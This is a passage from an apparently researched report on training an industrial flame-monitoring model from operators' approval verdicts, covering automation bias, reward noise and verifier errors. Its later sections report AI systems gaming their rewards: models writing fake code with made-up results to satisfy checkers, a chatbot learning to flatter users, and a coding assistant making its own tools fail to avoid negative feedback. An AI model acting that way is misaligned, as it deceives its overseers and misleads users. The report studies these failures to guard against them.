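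*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the decline as affecting mainly praise for repeated good behaviour. That could distort voluntary flame verdicts. If a model is accurate 95 percent of the time, the operator with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 would approve 870 of 1,000 predictions and reject 130. If the operator reported every rejection but only one approval in ten, the software would receive 87 approvals and 130 rejections, and the model would appear to be wrong most of the time.

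MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER can unlearn good behaviour when praise fades, because its design assumes that people judge an action the same way however well the agent is doing. They designed an alternative, COACH, which treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Silence therefore leaves a good habit unchanged. This suits a trainer who responds to progress, but a flame operator is supposed to judge the prediction itself. If operators do, COACH would wrongly treat a routine "accurate" as a sign that the model had just done better than usual.

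## Does seeing the machine's answer first change the verdict?

In most experiments, people who see a machine's answer first move their own judgement toward it, even when it is wrong. A flame operator who did the same would approve more predictions, both accurate and inaccurate. None of the experiments below used flames, but in one, pathologists estimated a percentage from images, and in another, students supervised a simulated oxygen supply.

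### Checking a number and estimating one

Operators must study the flame to estimate the oxygen level themselves. If they are instead shown a prediction of 12.4 percent and asked whether it is right, they may look only for signs that fit it, or not look at the flame at all.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly produced by an AI, against tables from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Judging a flame probably resembles the harder cases. The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the participants' mistakes the suggestions caused.

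Anchoring is the pull of a number on later estimates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and complacency is a failure to monitor a system because one expects it to work. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that automation bias and complacency overlap. Someone who follows wrong advice may have weighed the evidence and sided with the machine, or may never have looked at it.

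Researchers often measure anchoring by the "weight of advice":

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an operator would have estimated the oxygen at 11.0 percent but settles on 11.6 after seeing a prediction of 12.4. The weight is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. If operators approve predictions within 1 point of their own estimate, this one would have rejected 12.4 based on the estimate of 11.0 but approves it based on 11.6.

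### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category:

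| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but they compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

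Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without AI and 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings either way.

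A machine can also mislead people by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. An oxygen estimate in the normal range might similarly reassure an operator who would otherwise have noticed a problem.

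But the same readers didn't accept everything the AI marked. On healthy cases with false marks, they correctly judged there was no cancer 39 percent of the time with the AI and 21 percent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged without the AI. Only two flagged it with the AI, although the AI put three marks on it. The readers flagged fewer cases in both groups, so the AI may have made them more reluctant to flag anything, as well as less attentive to unmarked areas.

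### Pathologists who estimated a percentage

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the task closest to reading oxygen from a flame. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. The AI's cell detection was highly accurate on about half the images and made many errors on the rest.

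The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake 29 times but abandoned a correct answer 38 times.

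In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 without the time limit to 0.48 with it, so a busy operator might rely on the prediction more.

The 0.44 probably overstates anchoring. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and when the AI was right, a fresh unaided estimate would also often have been closer to the AI's number. Some of the 38 abandoned answers might have changed anyway, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how many.

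If the weight did carry over to flames, it would reduce the gap between the operator's estimate and the prediction by 44 percent. An operator who meant to accept errors of up to 1 point would in effect accept a gap of about 1.8 points from their unaided estimate. The table applies this to the two hypothetical operators from the earlier calculation, who judge a model with a typical error of 1.12:

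| Operator's typical error | Anchoring | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | No | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 1.57 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Both operators approve far more predictions. J rises slightly for the imprecise operator, as it did with the more lenient cut-off in the earlier calculation, and falls by about two-fifths for the precise one. In practice, skilled operators might be harder to sway, since the more experienced experts in the pathology study relied less on the AI.

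### Judging before and after the reveal

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether seeing an AI's assessment first changes people's judgments. They gave 150 people three criminal cases with witness testimony and an assessment of each defendant's guilt that supposedly came from an AI. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the testimony. Of those who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66 percent gave the answer the testimony supported, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the assessment first.

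The advantage largely disappeared once the first group saw the assessment too. When they had to confirm or change it, only 43 percent were correct, compared with 34 percent of the other group at the same step. That difference could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong assessment outright, and many of the others apparently compromised on a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave similar results.

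Radiologists were misled by an AI about equally often whether they saw its answer before or after making their own judgement, in a study by Pesapane and colleagues described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). The researchers shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the six radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36 percent) when the AI's answer came first, and abandoned a correct first judgement for it in 61 of 180 (34 percent) when it came second.

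Both rates fell by about half when the AI also showed which parts of the image had influenced it. However, every radiologist used this version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced online shoppers most when they saw the summaries first, and often changed nothing when they had already read the reviews themselves. A late suggestion may therefore sway people less when their opinion is firm than when it is tentative, and an operator's reading of a flame is likely to be tentative.

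Operators can only give a verdict on a prediction after seeing it. Having them judge the flame first would therefore protect the training data only if the software recorded their estimate before showing the prediction.

### When seeing the answer helps

Machine advice can also improve people's judgement. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested 70 doctors on written medical cases. The doctors scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first, and 82 percent when they answered first and then revised. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. The AI scored 87 percent alone, so the doctors had good reason to consider its advice. On decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher than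 those who answered first.

RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammography examinations, in which AI support made the radiologists more accurate at detecting cancer.

These studies measured the quality of people's final decisions, but a training signal has a different purpose. If a flame model is usually closer to the true oxygen level than the operator is, the operator can get a better estimate by adopting the model's number. An operator who always did this, though, would approve every prediction, so J would be 0 and the model would have nothing to learn from.

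### Deference in the verdict table

Suppose an operator who checks every prediction has a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.25, for a J of 0.60. The operator then starts accepting a share *a* of predictions unread, as in the earlier example of lapses of attention:

new TPR = a + (1 − a) × old TPR

new FPR = a + (1 − a) × old FPR

new J = (1 − a) × old J

If *a* is 40 percent, the TPR is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.91, the FPR is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55, and J is 0.36. The table shows the effect on 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are accurate:

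| Accepted unread | TPR | FPR | J | Approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 730 | 830 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 784 | 824 |
| 40% | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 838 | 818 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 946 | 806 |

Seeing the machine's answer first hardly changes the number of correct verdicts, because the extra approvals of accurate predictions nearly offset the extra approvals of inaccurate ones. But if the operator accepts 40 percent of predictions without reading them, the average reward for an inaccurate prediction rises from −0.50 to +0.10.

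This is a calculation, and nobody has measured what share of predictions flame operators accept unread. It also assumes that operators choose which predictions to accept unread at random. They would do less damage if they accepted only the most plausible ones unread, as long as plausible predictions were usually accurate.

### Trust, checking and distrust

Operators have less reason to check a model with a good record, so the share of predictions they accept without checking could grow as the model improves. The best test of this idea comes from Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft system that controlled oxygen, pressure and other conditions. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and students could check the diagnosis against the raw readings. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong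 diagnosis.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen it fail early on also checked 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for those who had not. Their trust fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully even then.

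The evidence that success makes people check less is weaker. Trust rose as the aid kept working, but checking didn't decline significantly during the session. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the aid's wrong diagnosis than those who had seen five. Two hours may have been too short for complacency to develop, and operators can work with a model for months.

People may not use evidence even when it is on screen. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. So a record that an operator looked at the flame wouldn't prove that the operator had judged it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does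 not disappear with simple practice.

Flame operators seldom learn that a verdict was wrong, so the model may also seem more accurate to them than it is. When the operator in the table accepts 40 percent of predictions unread, the overall approval rate is 84 percent, although only 80 percent of predictions are accurate. Managers who mistook the approval rate for accuracy might encourage even less checking.

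People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a system after seeing it err, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people did this even when the algorithms outperformed humans. If the operator in the table rejected 40 percent of predictions unread, the TPR would fall to 0.51 and the FPR to 0.15. J would again be 0.36, but approvals would drop from 730 to 438.

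Early errors don't always cause distrust. In the emissions experiment, people who saw three wrong suggestions first judged later ones about as well as people who saw three correct ones first, perhaps because nobody told them which suggestions were wrong. Distrust can also be limited to the kind of error people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that people who had experienced missed alarms became more careful about alarms but not about the same aid's diagnoses.

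### The cost of saying no

A screen can encourage approval by making rejection more work. Beck and colleagues told half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, as in the deference table. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the other half's, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. A flame monitor with a one-click "accurate" button and a "no" that requires a written reason would probably have a similar effect, though the experiment tested corrections, not reasons.

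In Catalonia, officials who use a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend can confirm its assessment themselves, but a second person must approve any change. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may discourage changes, but these figures can't separate its effect from trust in the system.

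An "I don't know" button may not help much once a prediction is on the screen. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake declined to answer 35 percent of the time when they worked alone, but only 1 percent of the time with AI advice. When money was at stake, people with AI advice declined 7 percent of the time and overrode wrong advice more often. Beck and colleagues, however, found no clear benefit from a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants, possibly because participants were already doing their best.

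Managers could have a similar influence. If they treat a high rejection rate as a sign that an operator is uncooperative, operators have a reason to approve when in doubt. None of these experiments tested this, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Managers could avoid making approval the easier choice by asking operators to explain a sample of their approvals as well as their rejections.

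## What do wrong verdicts do to the model that learns from them?

Random mistakes mostly slow the model's learning, as long as operators approve accurate predictions more often than inaccurate ones. Consistent mistakes do more damage because the model can learn to repeat them, and collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Most of the evidence comes from language models that solve mathematics and programming problems, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen at a furnace.

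### The cost of random mistakes

As noted earlier, J is half the gap in average reward between accurate and inaccurate predictions. This holds for any operator, because a prediction with a probability q of approval earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average:

(2 × TPR − 1) − (2 × FPR − 1) = 2 × (TPR − FPR) = 2J

This gap matters more than the rewards themselves because PPO compares each reward with an expected one. An inaccurate prediction can have a positive average reward and still become less likely if accurate predictions have a higher one.

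If an operator presses the wrong button at random in a fraction e of cases, the TPR is 1 − e and the FPR is e, so

J = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

An operator who is wrong 10 percent of the time has a J of 0.8, and one who is wrong half the time has a J of 0.

Detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many verdicts, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of verdicts. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/J². Suppose a plant compares two versions of a model, one accurate on 60 percent of frames and the other on 50 percent. The table shows how many verdicts each version needs before the better one has a 95 percent chance of getting more approvals.

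| Operator | TPR | FPR | J | Verdicts per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 133 |
| Operator from the first example | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | about 350 |
| Operator less precise than the model | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | about 5,700 |

The operator in the last row has the J of 0.15 calculated earlier. A model learning from this operator needs about 43 times as many verdicts as one learning from the perfect judge, close to the factor of 44 given by 1/J².

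Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, found the same dependence for bandit problems, the single-step kind of learning that flame monitoring resembles. In their setting, people randomly change some of their answers to protect their privacy. They proved a limit on how much reward a learner loses while finding the best option, and this limit grows as 1/J². However, their algorithms require the rate of wrong answers as an input, which a plant would have to measure.

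### When noise changes only the speed

*Rate or Fate?* describes how a model changes over many rounds of training with a noisy reward. It considers a language model that answers the same question repeatedly. A share p of its answers are bad and the rest are good. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces a group of answers, and a checker approves or rejects each one. It approves good answers at the TPR and bad ones at the FPR.
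2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. On average, good answers now score J/σ more than bad ones.
3. The algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

If each step is small, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

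where η is the step size. The equation is the same for rewards of 1 and 0 as for +1 and -1, because switching between them doubles both the gap and σ. Since everything except J is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above zero, bad answers become rarer until they almost disappear.
- If J is zero, nothing pushes the model either way, though it may drift by chance.
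- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

As long as J is positive, noise slows the model's learning but doesn't change what it finally learns. With a J of 0.5, training takes about twice as many steps.

For a plant with few verdicts, the 1/J² rule is a more realistic guide than the equation to how many it needs. Under that rule, a J of 0.5 requires four times as many verdicts. The two differ because the equation follows average rewards and ignores chance differences between small batches, which the plant also has to average out.

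Because of the factor [p(1 − p)]², learning is fastest when about half the answers are bad and very slow when nearly all are bad or nearly all good. A model that never produces a good answer cannot improve, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

### Two tests with programming problems

The researchers tested their equation on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using about 10,000 Python problems. Automatic tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers randomly changed some of the results to set the TPR and FPR. They trained the model five times at each setting and measured how many of 594 other problems it solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8 percent.

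| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the experiment did not show that noisy training eventually catches up.

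Even this short training run used about 160,000 graded programs, because the model attempted each problem eight times in each of two passes. At one verdict a minute, day and night, operators would need almost four months to give that many. If they run out of time or patience before then, slower learning leaves the plant with a worse model.

Noise can also lower the final accuracy if developers add a penalty for moving far from the original model, as they often do to keep training stable. According to *Rate or Fate?*, training then settles at a point that depends on J, and further training doesn't help.

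The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that the kind of mistake matters too. The model learned more from the checker that approved only good programs than from the one that approved all the good programs and most of the bad ones. The equation predicts this for a model that is usually wrong, because a rare approval is valuable when it is always deserved. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the equation predicts the opposite order. That model would learn about 2.6 times as fast from an operator who never rejects an accurate prediction as from one with the same J who never approves an inaccurate one. This applies only to random mistakes.

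Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a larger model tolerated a good deal of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. During training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the researchers reversed the test results for all 16 at once with a set probability. The model's score, roughly the share of tests its programs passed, was 0.487 before training.

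| Share of groups reversed | J | Best score | Share of the noise-free gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 | 98% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.599 | 27% |

The scores in this table only make sense when compared with the untrained model's 0.487. A score of 0.599 is two-thirds of the best result, but only about a quarter of the possible gain. Surprisingly, the model improved even when the reversed results carried no information. One reason is that the researchers subtracted 0.25 whenever an answer contained no properly marked block of code, and they never reversed this penalty, so the model could still learn to present its code correctly. The scores are also the best from many checks during training, which favours lucky results.

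A flame model could improve for similarly irrelevant reasons. For example, if operators always rejected answers without a number, the model would learn to give one even if their other verdicts were random.

The type of noise was also unusually mild. When the researchers reversed a group, they reversed every comparison in it, but over many groups the correct comparisons still outnumbered the reversed ones. Changing results for individual programs scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a noise rate of 10 percent, these individual changes lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals over the same period of training. Operators judge one prediction at a time, so their mistakes are more like the individual changes.

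Random noise sometimes does more harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent without noise. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when 30 percent of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

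Mistakes are random if their probability depends only on whether the prediction is accurate, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as the size of the number or the look of the flame. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by using deliberately faulty checkers to train models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

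| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

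With the "Certainly" checker, the models learned to open with that word but mostly kept reasoning correctly. With the "python" checker, they learned to write imitation code followed by a made-up result, and they stopped calculating properly because the checker approved these answers.

The checker that approved near misses most resembles a flame operator. The researchers note that real checkers may accept approximate answers because of sensor noise or limited measurement precision. Within about 50 updates, almost all the models' wrong answers were close enough for the checker to approve. Nearly every answer then received the same reward, and learning stalled. Training would likewise do little to improve a flame model once most of its estimates fell within the operator's tolerance. That is a problem if the tolerance reflects an operator's leniency rather than the plant's deliberate choice.

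Egashira and colleagues then made the checker approve near misses on only one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that approving errors in only one direction pushes a model toward overestimating or underestimating. A lower error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee a better result.

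Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the same error repeatedly. In one study, a language model used as the checker tended to approve answers that began as if reasoning would follow. 94 percent of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

A model that outputs only a number can still exploit operators' mistakes, though in fewer ways than one that writes text. If operators approve almost any prediction in the furnace's normal range, the model can learn to keep its predictions in that range. The furnace study's model, LLaVA, answers in text, so if operators see that text on the screen, it could also learn phrases that they find convincing.

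### Operators who read every flame too high

Suppose the true oxygen level is 6.0 percent and the tolerance is 0.5 points. The operators judge flames fairly consistently, but they all learned from a misleading photograph and read every flame 1 point too high. Their readings of this flame therefore average 7.0, with a typical random error of 0.5 around that value. They approve an estimate if it is within 0.5 points of their own reading. For an estimate x, the chance of approval is

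F((x − 6.5) / 0.5) − F((x − 7.5) / 0.5)

where F is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Model's estimate | Actual error | Chance of approval | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | −0.5 | 2% | −0.95 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 16% | −0.69 |
| 6.5 | +0.5 | 48% | −0.05 |
| 7.0 | +1.0 | 68% | +0.37 |
| 7.5 | +1.5 | 48% | −0.05 |
| 8.0 | +2.0 | 16% | −0.69 |

An estimate of 7.0 earns the most reward, but it is wrong. Collecting 100,000 verdicts instead of 100 would only make these averages more precise and the model more likely to settle on 7.0. If the operators' errors were purely random, the approval rate would peak at 6.0. More random error would lower and flatten the peak but wouldn't move it.

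Measuring J at the start of training might not reveal the problem. The next table shows how the same operators would judge models of different precision if the models' errors followed a bell curve centred on the true value.

| Model's typical error | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.11 | +0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 |

The imprecise model makes many errors of several points, which even these operators can recognise, so J is slightly positive. As the model improves, more of its inaccurate estimates are close to 7.0, where the operators approve them, and J becomes negative. The reassuring result in *Rate or Fate?* requires J to stay positive throughout training, and a consistent bias can prevent that.

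The approval rate would make training look successful even as the model became less accurate. With a typical error of 1.0, 38 percent of the model's predictions are accurate and operators approve 24 percent. If the model learned to predict exactly 1 point too high, none of its predictions would be accurate, but operators would approve 68 percent of them.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when rewards rise while correctness falls in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where automatic checkers grade the model's answers. They also showed that the data available during training is generally not enough to identify which approved answers are wrong. Finding them takes separate checks of correctness, which at a furnace would mean comparing approved predictions with a reference measurement.

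Operators also tend to confirm the model's mistakes when they share its bias, as in the earlier example of dust on the camera. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparable case in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. The model's average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

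### How much applies to people and furnaces?

The gap of 2J and the factor of roughly 1/J² follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any learner that relies on average rewards. The biased-operator example also applies, as long as the model can produce the estimate that operators prefer. The amounts of noise that language models tolerated are much less likely to apply to flame monitoring. Even among language models the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a model from the Qwen family. These models also got many attempts at each problem, while a furnace operator usually judges one estimate per frame.

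In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people judged 800 machine translations, some by rating them on a five-point scale and others by comparing pairs. The researchers conclude that successful learning from human rewards depends on how reliable the ratings are, even though any single rating is ambiguous and incomplete.

In their study of facial feedback, Li and colleagues tested more directly how the accuracy of feedback affects learning. Museum visitors trained a video-game character by pressing one key for +1 and another for -1. The researchers trained a neural network to guess from video of each visitor's face which key the visitor had pressed. They then replayed the recorded training sessions with the guesses in place of the key presses.

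The guesses were least accurate for visitors who received no special instructions and most accurate for those who competed with friends or family and were also told to use facial expressions. If the real key presses count as correct, J can be calculated for all four groups:

| Visitors | Positive presses guessed correctly | Negative presses guessed correctly | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 62% | 69% | 0.31 |
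| Told to use facial expressions | 65% | 73% | 0.38 |
| Competing | 75% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Competing and told to use facial expressions | 79% | 75% | 0.54 |

In the first three groups, the character learned only slightly more from the guesses than from random feedback. In the fourth, it scored about 10, compared with about 20 when it learned from the real key presses. The researchers describe these scores as close, although the first is about half the second.

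A positive J was therefore not enough for useful learning in these short sessions of at most 2,800 time steps. Errors in the guesses were probably not random, since some people's faces are harder to read than others. The replays were also limited to situations and actions from the original sessions, so the character could not try new actions and receive feedback on them.

### Different operators on different shifts

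When several operators give verdicts on the same mix of predictions, the model learns from their average TPR and FPR, and therefore from their average J. If one operator has a J of 0.60, another has a J of 0.10, and each gives half the verdicts, the combined J is 0.35.

Adding the weaker operator's verdicts can reduce the information available to the model. Under the 1/J² rule, the information in a set of verdicts is proportional to their number times J². This gives 1,000 × 0.35², or about 123, for 1,000 verdicts from both operators, and 500 × 0.60², or 180, for only the better operator's 500. The model would learn more if the plant discarded the weaker operator's verdicts, but the plant would first have to know which operator was better.

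Differences in operators' tolerance also add noise, because the reward for the same error depends on who is on shift. They don't push the model's estimates up or down if strict and lenient operators see the same kinds of flames, since both give the best rewards to estimates near the true value. But if the algorithm expects the same average reward on every shift, most of the model's predictions on a lenient operator's shift, including many of its errors, will get a higher reward than expected. These effects cancel out only over many shifts.

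In theory, a model can still learn when the error rates of its feedback change. *Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) presents a bandit algorithm that works even when the relation between true rewards and feedback changes over time, if the algorithm is given the current relation. A plant would therefore need to know the error rates of whoever is on shift and correct the rewards for those errors.

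### A night shift that sees different flames

Tired operators do more lasting damage if the flames they judge differ from those on other shifts. Suppose the furnace runs at low load at night, the flames are dim, and the oxygen level is often 9 percent. Operators near the end of a night shift stop studying the flame and approve any estimate between 5 and 7 percent, the usual range during the day. When the level is 9 percent, they approve an incorrect estimate of 6 and reject the correct one. Because dim flames look different from bright ones, the model learns to estimate about 6 percent whenever the flame is dim.

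Good verdicts from the day shift wouldn't necessarily correct this, because they concern bright flames. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* describes learning on one question at a time, and for a flame monitor a question corresponds to a kind of flame that the model can distinguish from others. If J is 0.60 on bright flames and −0.50 on dim ones, and a third of the verdicts concern dim flames, the overall J is about 0.23, which looks acceptable even though the model would get worse at night while improving during the day.

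*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally describes such errors with a function that gives the probability of a wrong judgement for each pair of options a person compares. People may err more often, for example, when the options look alike or when an important detail is hard to see. If the probability were the same for every pair, the errors would be ordinary random noise. Gupta and Joshi report that in some settings, errors that vary between pairs seriously impaired a leading method designed to resist noisy feedback, and that a method with no such protection often did better.

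They also find that systematic errors tied to particular inputs tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage when the model cannot exploit them. A flame model can exploit less because it doesn't control which flames it is given. But in the night-shift example, it can still output the number that tired operators approve.

### When the model outgrows its operators

Learning slows as a model improves, even if the operators stay the same. In the earlier calculation for an imprecise operator, J fell from 0.15 to 0.10 as the model's typical error dropped from 1.12 to 0.60. Under the 1/J² rule, detecting a given improvement then takes 100 times as many verdicts as it would with a perfect judge, up from about 44 times.

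Inaccurate predictions also became rarer, falling from 372 to 96 per 1,000. According to the equation in *Rate or Fate?*, both changes together would make the share of inaccurate predictions fall about 11 times more slowly than at the start. Most of this slowdown comes from the rarity of inaccurate predictions and would occur even with a perfect judge.

Operators will probably judge less reliably as the model improves, because people often miss rare errors. In the earlier example, J falls from 0.60 to 0.23 when an operator adjusts to a model that is right 95 percent of the time. That drop alone would increase the number of verdicts needed nearly sevenfold.

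Automatic checkers can also become less reliable as the models they judge improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of checkers that grade answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers these checkers rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models producing the answers became stronger, possibly because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

If J reaches zero, further training can move the model away from what it has already learned, because each batch of verdicts still contains chance differences and the algorithm still adjusts the model to them. Without a stopping point, the furnace study's training cycle would keep updating the model after the verdicts had stopped being informative.

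## What has gone wrong in deployed systems that learned from human approval?

Chatbots trained on users' approval have learned to flatter them. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. A coding assistant learned to avoid negative feedback by making its own tools fail. Nobody appears to have documented a comparable failure in an industrial monitor, so what follows about flame monitoring is inference. The nearest industrial case is a simulated penicillin reactor studied by Gerold and colleagues, in which some controllers exceeded a safety limit after learning from an expert's preferences. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because a plant that never compares operators' judgments with instrument readings would probably not notice the problem.

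### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

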